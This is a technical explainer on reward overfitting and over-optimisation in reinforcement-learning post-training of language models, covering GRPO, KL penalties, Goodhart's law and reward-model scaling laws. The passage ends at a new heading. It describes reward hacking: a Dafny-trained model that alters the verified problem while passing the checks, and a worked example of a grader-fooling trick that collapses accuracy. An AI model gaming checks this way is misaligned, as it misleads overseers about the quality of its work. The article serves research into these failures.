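# Overfitting to the training reward in long reinforcement-learning runs, and the loss of transfer to other tasks

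## Reinforcement-learning post-training and what can go wrong as reward rises

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training comes next, and Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe its usual stages in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce outputs that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it to produce outputs that pass an automatic check, such as a maths answer that matches the known one. In both kinds of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

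Reinforcement-learning post-training is often very effective at raising the training reward. But the reward can keep rising after the model has stopped improving at anything else, and sometimes while its other abilities get worse. People call this overfitting to the reward, a term that covers several different failures. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a run works.

### The training loop

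A run begins with a saved model, called the starting model. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt. At each step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts, such as maths questions, and the policy writes several complete outputs, called rollouts, for each one. Each rollout receives a number called its reward. The trainer then updates the model's weights to make higher-reward rollouts more likely and lower-reward ones less likely. The next step samples from the updated policy, so the training data changes as the model does. One pass over all the prompts is an epoch, and a copy of the model saved at a given step is a checkpoint.

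"Better" needs a standard of comparison. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. It computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

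Suppose two of eight rollouts for a question are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token (word piece) in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so a muddled step in a correct solution is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

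If all eight rollouts for a question are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a run that rewarded only final outcomes and got no learning signal at 137 of its 150 steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to rare successes. A lone correct rollout among eight has an advantage of about 2.65, whereas each correct rollout in an even split has an advantage of 1. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a bias towards questions on which nearly all the rollouts agree. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but it therefore gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions.

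Two other parts of the formula limit the size of the change. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model, usually the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question on about 144,000 questions, and its model's accuracy on the MATH set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The advantage depends only on the tasks in the batch, so losing an unrelated skill during the run does not lower the reward.

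### Where the reward comes from

In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Its score for an output becomes the reward. A reward model can score anything that people can judge, but it only learns to approximate their judgments. Lambert treats its score as a proxy that at best correlates with how useful the trained model is to its users.

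Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program called a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published post-training recipe, named the method. Its verifier gives 10 points for a correct output and none otherwise. For a maths problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, and for an instruction with a checkable constraint, it runs a small test written for that constraint. The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts.

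Open-ended work such as medical advice has no exact answers or unit tests. A developer can instead write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, and have another language model grade each rollout against it. The rubric score looks more objective than a preference score, but it still depends on the grader's judgement and on what the rubric leaves out.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that verifiers such as compilers and formal proof checkers eliminate the gap between the reward and the goal, because a model cannot trick them. The drawbacks it identifies are a yes-or-no signal with no partial credit and the small number of domains that allow such checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) is more cautious, because the check may still differ from the goal. It rates the gap as low for maths and unit tests, medium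 for search answers scored by overlap with a reference text, and high for checks on how a model searches, such as whether it cites a source or keeps costs down.

Even a reward based on a proof checker seems open to exploitation. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools prove that code meets a stated specification. The overall reward does not distinguish between several behaviours, including altering the problem being verified while still passing the checks against cheating, so a proof can be valid without showing that the program solves the original problem.

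### KL divergence, entropy and pass@k

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) comes up in nearly every study of these runs. It measures how far the policy has moved from another model, usually the starting model. It is the sum over all outputs of P × ln(P/Q), where P is the policy's probability for an output and Q is the starting model's. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though people often call it "KL distance".

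A model has far too many possible outputs to sum over. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, practitioners instead estimate the KL divergence by sampling outputs from the policy and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Many recipes penalise drift by a multiple of this estimate. RLHF with PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss, which each update tries to reduce. Several recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty.

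Entropy measures how spread out the policy's own probabilities are, and is calculated as minus the sum of P × ln P. In the same example it falls from 0.69 to 0.33. Entropy and KL divergence usually change together in training, but a policy that goes from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 has the same entropy as before and a KL divergence of about 1.76. A rapid early fall in entropy is called entropy collapse, which *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes as overconfidence that cuts exploration short. This is a concern with GRPO because rollouts that all get the same reward provide no learning signal.

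Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary single-sample accuracy. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random k of the n would include at least one of those:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

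where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the eight rollouts with two correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. The difference can be just as large on real tasks. Chen and colleagues' code model solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Sampling settings matter too: for one of their smaller models, a low-randomness setting gave the best pass@1 and a much more random one the best pass@100. Pass@k at large k therefore depends on the spread of a model's attempts as well as on their average quality, and researchers still dispute how to read a fall in it.

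### From game levels to language models

Researchers were measuring overfitting in reinforcement learning before anyone applied the method to large language models at scale. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels on demand, so that they could train agents on some levels and test them on others. Agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, they solved 89% and 88%, and the better of two network designs had nearly closed the gap by 4,000. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as the standard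 Atari benchmark does. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game.

Training language models on preferences brought a different problem, because the reward was itself a learned network whose errors a policy could exploit. Gao and colleagues charted how quality first rises and then falls as a policy pursues such a reward. RLVR, which spread after late 2024, removed the learned reward network, and Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to this kind of failure. However, RLVR resembles the game setting in making many passes over a limited set of problems. One set of experiments in *Tulu 3* made about 13 passes over the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions.

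### Four meanings of "overfitting to the reward"

The CoinRun agents overfitted in the ordinary sense that they improved on the training problems but not on unseen problems of the same kind. Language models can do this too. By the end of the Dafny run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the training reward had reached 0.752 while the reward on held-out problems had dropped to 0.539. The drop is stronger evidence of overfitting than the gap between the two rewards. Harder held-out problems could explain the gap but not the drop, since their difficulty did not change during the run.

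Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. Overfitting shows up as a gap between a policy's scores on training data and on new data, using the same measure. In over-optimisation, the policy improves on the training reward (the proxy) for both old and new prompts, but that reward no longer tracks what the developer wanted (the true reward, or gold score). Using new prompts therefore does not fix over-optimisation.

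*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares policies trained from the same SFT model for 150 steps against different verifiers, all scored by an exact verifier on 96 unseen items. Training on the exact verifier raised the true reward from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Training on a deliberately weakened verifier gave a proxy score of 0.940 but lowered the true reward to 0.667. The test set is small and the two exact-verifier runs ended at 0.838 and 0.905, so the precise figures warrant some caution, but it is harder to attribute the opposite directions of change to chance. Output length looked unremarkable throughout, so a developer watching for padded answers would have missed the problem.

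Rubrics can fail in the same way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical prompts and tested it on a separate medical benchmark. The proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the gold score had fallen.

A run can also improve the trained domain and leave others where they were. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on maths alone, with a verifier. Some of its results on other benchmarks:

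| Benchmark | Before | After maths-only RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 58.5 | 82.9 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended chat) | 26.5 | 64.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 43.4 |

Training on maths greatly improved performance on code and chat but did not improve it on science questions. Some of the large gains may have come from the base model learning to answer in the expected form, which almost any post-training would teach it. A companion run on web questions with checkable answers lowered the GPQA score to 38.9.

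*Tulu 3* started from a model that had already been through SFT and preference training, and its scores changed less. At 8 billion parameters, RLVR raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6, while the safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Some runs scored even higher on the targeted tests, but those models tended to do worse on the other tests, and the developers chose an earlier checkpoint. The term "other domains" needs defining in each case. *DeepSeekMath* reports gains on tasks that it counts as out-of-domain, but the ones in its comparison are also maths benchmarks, some of them in Chinese.

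Finally, pass@1 can rise while the variety of outputs falls. For example, a starting model that solves each of two problems 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of about 97%. If training leaves the policy always solving one and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@10 falls to 50%. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this pattern as a common finding when only the final answer earns reward.

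Loss of variety in content or wording is a related but separate matter, since a policy can settle on one style and still solve every problem it used to solve. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning straight from a base model. Those rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for code kept 88%. Fully post-trained models lost more, yet graders preferred their news summaries far more often than the base model's. Whether such a loss matters depends on what the model is for. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward is enough to cause it, even when the reward is not flawed.

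These failures can occur together or alone. Suppose a developer trains a model to multiply three-digit numbers and checks every answer with a calculator. The training reward is then the same as the true reward, so over-optimisation is impossible. If the developer repeats the same fifty problems for a hundred epochs, the model may memorise their products and still fail on new problems. If every step uses fresh problems, memorisation is no longer a concern, and accuracy on unseen products might rise from 60% to 99%. The model may still have gone from using three methods of multiplication to using one. Training also changed weights that the model uses to translate French. The run included no French prompts, and the calculator could not have marked French answers, so the developer would have to test translation separately to find out whether it improved, stayed the same or got worse.

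## Why optimising one reward concentrates a model's behaviour

If a model can earn full reward with any of three multiplication methods, the best policy under an exact reward and a KL penalty uses all three in the same proportions as the starting model. But gradient training tends not to reach that policy, and a slight error in the reward can change which policy is best.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

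Let β be the multiple of the KL divergence that a recipe subtracts as a penalty. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is then

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the policy's probability for output y, π₀(y) is the starting model's, and r(y) is the reward. The policy's probabilities must sum to 1. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiates with respect to π(y), and sets the derivative to zero.

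r(y) − β(ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula multiplies each output's old probability by exp(r(y)/β), which depends only on that output's reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the starting model as the prior and this multiplier as the evidence.

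Suppose a maths question has two correct routes, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The starting model takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An exact verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.5, A and B each get a multiplier of exp(2), or about 7.39, and C gets 1. After normalising, the probabilities are about 0.605, 0.363 and 0.033. At β = 0.1, C almost vanishes, and A and B have probabilities of about 0.625 and 0.375. The ratio of A to B stays at 5:3 because both routes always get the same multiplier.

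Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the starting model with its wrong outputs removed, which he calls the filtered model. Of all the policies that are always right, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. This divergence is −ln(starting accuracy), which is −ln(0.8), or 0.22, in the example and 4.6 for a question that the starting model gets right 1% of the time.

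The same β therefore has different effects on different questions. Dymetman calculates that β must be about 0.23 for 90% accuracy to be optimal if the starting accuracy is 10%, and about 0.45 if it is 50%.

Some recipes periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that optimising in these rounds has the same result as optimising once against the original reference with a different β. Each round applies the formula's multiplier again, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1. A long run with regular resets therefore has a much weaker penalty than its stated β suggests.

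With no penalty, every policy that puts all its probability on correct outputs earns the maximum reward, as Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. If routes A and B both lead to correct outputs, always taking A earns the same reward as alternating between them. Which of these policies the model ends up with depends on the course of training.

### One gradient step on the same numbers

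A language model does not jump to the optimum. It stores a score, or logit, for each option, and converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. A plain policy-gradient step changes each logit in proportion to

probability × (reward − mean reward)

The mean reward in the three-route example is 0.8. With a step size of 1, the logit changes are:

- Route A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10
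- Route B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06
- Route C: 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16

The new probabilities are about 0.531, 0.306 and 0.164. Both correct routes became more likely, but the ratio of A to B rose from 1.67 to 1.73. The verifier scored them equally, but A gained more because the policy takes it more often and so gives it more of the credit.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the general rule that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their values of probability times advantage. Here that difference is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. A larger lead makes the difference larger, so the lead reinforces itself. Repeating the calculation in small steps until the policy is right 99% of the time leaves A with a probability of roughly 0.78 and B with 0.21. The KL-regularised optimum with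 the same accuracy would give them 0.62 and 0.37.

The narrowing in this example comes from the training path, not the optimum. The paper also describes collapse as inevitable and exponential, with or without KL regularisation, which seems too strong. In the example, the advantage of a correct answer is 1 minus the accuracy, so it falls from 0.2 to 0.01 as accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, and the drift slows with it. (GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation, so it falls only from 0.5 to 0.1 and the narrowing lasts longer.) A KL penalty also adds its own gradient, which is zero at the start, when the policy and the starting model are identical, and pulls the ratio back towards 5:3 as the two move apart. The paper's rule covers only the reward term, which is the only term in recipes that now omit the penalty.

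Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, which puts rare routes at a further disadvantage. With eight rollouts, a route that has a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of batches. In the rest, it gets no credit and usually loses probability as the other correct routes gain. According to Lochab and colleagues, this loss becomes hard to reverse once a route's probability is far below 1 divided by the number of rollouts, because the policy then rarely samples the route and so rarely reinforces it. More rollouts per prompt lower that threshold.

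One test used a small artificial policy with three correct outputs, so that every probability could be read exactly. GRPO without a KL penalty eventually moved the policy's probability onto whichever correct output had been most likely at the start. When all the outputs started out equally likely, chance in the early samples determined which one it was.

### When the optimum itself is narrow

The formula for the optimum assumes the policy can have any probabilities, but a real network may be unable to represent the ones it needs. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot see the first symbol when choosing the third. It can be reliably correct only if the middle symbol indicates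 what the first one was, and the simplest way to ensure this is to repeat one symbol throughout.

Gradient ascent found this solution. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Dymetman attributes the collapse to a small β combined with a limited model. That explains why the policy lost the other six correct sequences, but not why it also lost 111 and 222 at β = 0.1. The same model could have split its probability among all three in their starting proportions, which would have been just as accurate with a smaller KL divergence. Producing only 000 is therefore not optimal for any positive β, even among the policies this model can represent, so the training path again looks like the cause.

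GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum itself tends to be concentrated under common settings, including a weak KL penalty and equal verifiable rewards. This is consistent with the three-route example, because equal rewards preserve the starting model's ratio between correct routes. If the starting model takes one correct route a thousand times as often as another, the optimum will too. The imbalance comes from the starting model, and the KL-regularised objective does not reward the policy for correcting it.

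### How small scoring errors grow

Unequal scores change the optimum much more. Suppose a grader gives route B 1.05 because of its style, where A gets 1. The optimal ratio of B to A is then 0.6 × exp(0.05/β), so the same 0.05 error has a larger effect as β shrinks. At β = 1 the ratio is 0.63, barely different from the starting ratio. At β = 0.1 the two routes are almost equally likely, and at β = 0.01 B is 89 times as likely as A.

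Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version for strategies, which are groups of outputs that training tends to reinforce together. Once the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies, divided by β, passes a finite threshold, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. In the example, B reaches 99% of the probability it shares with A when the gap divided by β is about 5.1. The theorem assumes that each strategy's reward is fixed, and it covers only a limited stretch of training. It also holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, so switching to that penalty does not prevent the concentration.

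Scoring errors that favour one correct route over another reduce variety but do no harm to accuracy. An error that favours a wrong answer can produce over-optimisation. Take the same example, but let 0.01 of C's 0.2 consist of a trick that fools the grader into giving 1.05. The other wrong answers still get 0, and both correct routes get 1. The optimum now depends on β as follows:

| β | Training reward | Accuracy |
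|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.81 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 1.001 | 98% |
| 0.02 | 1.007 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 35% |
| 0.005 | 1.05 | 0.4% |

At first the policy mainly drops the wrong answers that score 0, and accuracy rises. After that, it can raise the training reward only by using the trick more. As β falls from 0.1 to 0.005, the reward rises by only 0.05, while accuracy falls from 98% to almost zero.

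A penalty can limit this damage but not prevent it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training against a verifier that misjudges some answers. Without a penalty, the policy ends up either always right or always wrong, depending on the verifier's error rates. With a penalty of any positive weight β, it settles into a stable mixture of right and wrong answers. But when the verifier's errors favour wrong answers, that mixture approaches always being wrong as β approaches zero.

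### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for why optimising a proxy reward can work at first and then fail.

Their setting is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Each occupancy measure is a point in a high-dimensional space. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. In the three-route example, the polytope is a triangle with one corner for each route.

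Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so every reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. At zero degrees, they rank all policies identically. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction raises the true reward too.

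When training reaches a face of the surface, it can no longer move straight in the proxy's direction, so it turns and moves along the face, still gaining proxy reward. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward starts to fall. Training turns again at each further face, and each turn points it further from the proxy's direction, so each unit of distance gains less proxy reward than before and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

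This leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. Training should stop when

gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's reward vector

The distance is between occupancy measures, and the length counts only the part of the reward that can affect how policies rank. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy rises at less than half its maximum possible rate. At that point, some true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy would start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, for an optimiser whose rate of gain steadily declines, no other stopping point on the path gives a higher true reward in the worst case.

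They tested the idea on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, using proxies that blended the true reward with another random reward. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate for language models. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops training early enough to prevent a fall for any true reward within the angle, and most of those rewards would have kept rising.

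Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult. Every possible text prefix is a separate state, so a developer could only estimate the occupancy measure from rollouts, which takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. The developer also needs an upper bound on θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger. The rule may be more useful as a qualitative guide. When the proxy reward gains less per unit of drift, the developer has reason to check the true reward, even if the proxy is still rising.

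### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that how badly a policy close to the starting model can exploit the reward depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Developers often assume that staying close to the starting model is enough to prevent severe exploitation. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of its exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size increases.

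Suppose the proxy reward's error on an output from the starting model exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.15. If it instead produces outputs with errors above a million, but only once in 100,000 outputs, it still gains at least 10 points, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003. By exploiting larger errors more rarely, a policy can make the KL penalty arbitrarily small while keeping the same gain.

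Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting model stays arbitrarily small. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under such policies stays close to the starting model's, so a very high proxy reward comes with almost no real improvement.

The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β is more likely to drift far from the starting model, which could still improve the true reward. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model looked roughly normal. They then searched directly for high-scoring sequences. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required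 a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search was not exhaustive, and other reward models may behave differently.

A bounded reward prevents this particular failure, which is one advantage of a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. Over-optimisation can still happen with a bounded reward. In the table above, accuracy collapses even though the grader never gives more than 1.05.

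Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimum's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail without independence. In their example, a proxy is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on mediocre outputs. Selecting for very high scores then picks out mediocre outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores, and the average true quality ends up no better than before. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues charted.

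### How much drift the preference data can support

The accuracy of a reward model also depends on how many human comparisons it was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, separate two limits on what a policy can gain: the KL divergence the developer allows (K) and the number of comparisons (M).

They use a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which the developer chose without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

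σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K reflects how selective the policy can be. Picking the best of N samples requires a KL divergence of about ln N, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The part with M reflects how much the developer knows. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so on average the policy cannot do better than picking the best of those 2pM.

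For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data limit the gain to about 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to about 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to ln(pM), which is about 8.0 for the smaller dataset and 10.3 for the larger one. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The bound stops rising once K is large enough, but it does not predict a fall in the true reward. In their model, a proxy that equals the best estimate of the true reward given the data would not cause a fall at any K, so a fall requires a reward model that has learned something false from its data.

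To test the prediction about M, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true reward each small model could achieve on new prompts grew approximately as the square root of ln M. This curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation across settings. But for the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted about equally well, so the data support slow logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact formula.

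Aouad and colleagues either picked the best of many samples or reweighted samples by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the KL-regularised optimum directly. They did not train a policy by gradient steps, so any narrowing that occurs during such training could not affect their results.

### Why the theory does not predict transfer

All these results concern the task that earns the reward. Adding a KL penalty does not make them apply to other skills, because recipes normally calculate the penalty, like the reward, on the training prompts. A model can therefore forget French during a maths run without raising the penalty.

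Such a run can affect French only because both tasks use the same weights. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, works out how a small update on some prompts changes the model's output on another prompt. The size and direction of the change depend on the rewards and on a kernel, which measures how similar the model's internal processing is in the two contexts. One part of this kernel compares the features the model computes just before choosing a token, and the other compares how those features respond to changes in the weights.

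The features of different samples are rather alike. Their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. Tomihari proves that if the features never point in opposing directions, the first part of the kernel has the same effect in every context: rewarding a token in one context raises that token more than any other token in all the others, even where it doesn't belong. Because the policy tends to sample tokens that it already favours, this could make it more confident in every context. The overall effect may be quite different, because the second part of the kernel can distinguish between contexts and rollouts with negative advantages have the opposite effect.

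Huang and colleagues use a similar kernel for whole solutions, based on the dot product of two solutions' gradients. Reinforcing one solution makes the other more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative. Among correct answers to competition maths problems, solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods. The same calculation applies to outputs for different prompts, so a maths update could make good code more likely and good French less likely.

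## Experiments that compare the training reward with the true goal

To show that training on an imperfect reward helps at first and does harm later, an experiment must score each output with both the training reward and a better measure of quality that training never uses. People's judgements would be the natural second score, but most researchers can't afford enough of them to follow a whole run. They usually use a substitute, such as a larger model, a separate benchmark or a program that computes the right answer.

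### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, as the substitute for the true goal. They used it to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the policy's outputs were improving.

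They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights alone: it draws n outputs and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting model's gold score to zero, they fitted these curves:

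best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data, because they found the formulas by trying several.

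The reinforcement-learning curve has slope α − β − β ln d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the slope is zero when ln d = 1.5, so the curve peaks at d = 4.48, or a KL divergence of about 20.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

In these runs the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the peak in this example came at step 450, the policy would have made 80% of its peak gain by step 200 and lost a quarter of that peak gain by step 800. The curve is quite flat near the top, so the exact peak is hard to find, but stopping slightly early or late loses little of the gain.

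### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α stayed nearly the same. A small decrease in β can greatly increase the KL divergence at the peak, which is exp(2α/β − 2). In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 increases the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 106 and raises the best gold score from 1.79 to 3.09.

Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

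Policy size had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between training reward and gold score was also nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so a trend could exist outside that range.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", policies trained with different KL penalty weights had the same gold score whenever they had the same KL divergence. Increasing the penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as ending the run sooner. The penalty raised the training reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The paper warns that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

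An amount of KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of only about 10 with 60,000 samples. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the training reward rather than KL divergence.

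Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward would make the true score rise less than expected, but it would not explain why the score falls. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

If so, a developer could collect fresh comparisons during the run and retrain the reward model on them. Under their formula, splitting the same distance d into k equal rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score. With four rounds, the gold score at a KL divergence of 64 would be 5.78 instead of 1.35. This assumes that α and β stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances add. They did not test the prediction and expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

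### Training directly on preferences

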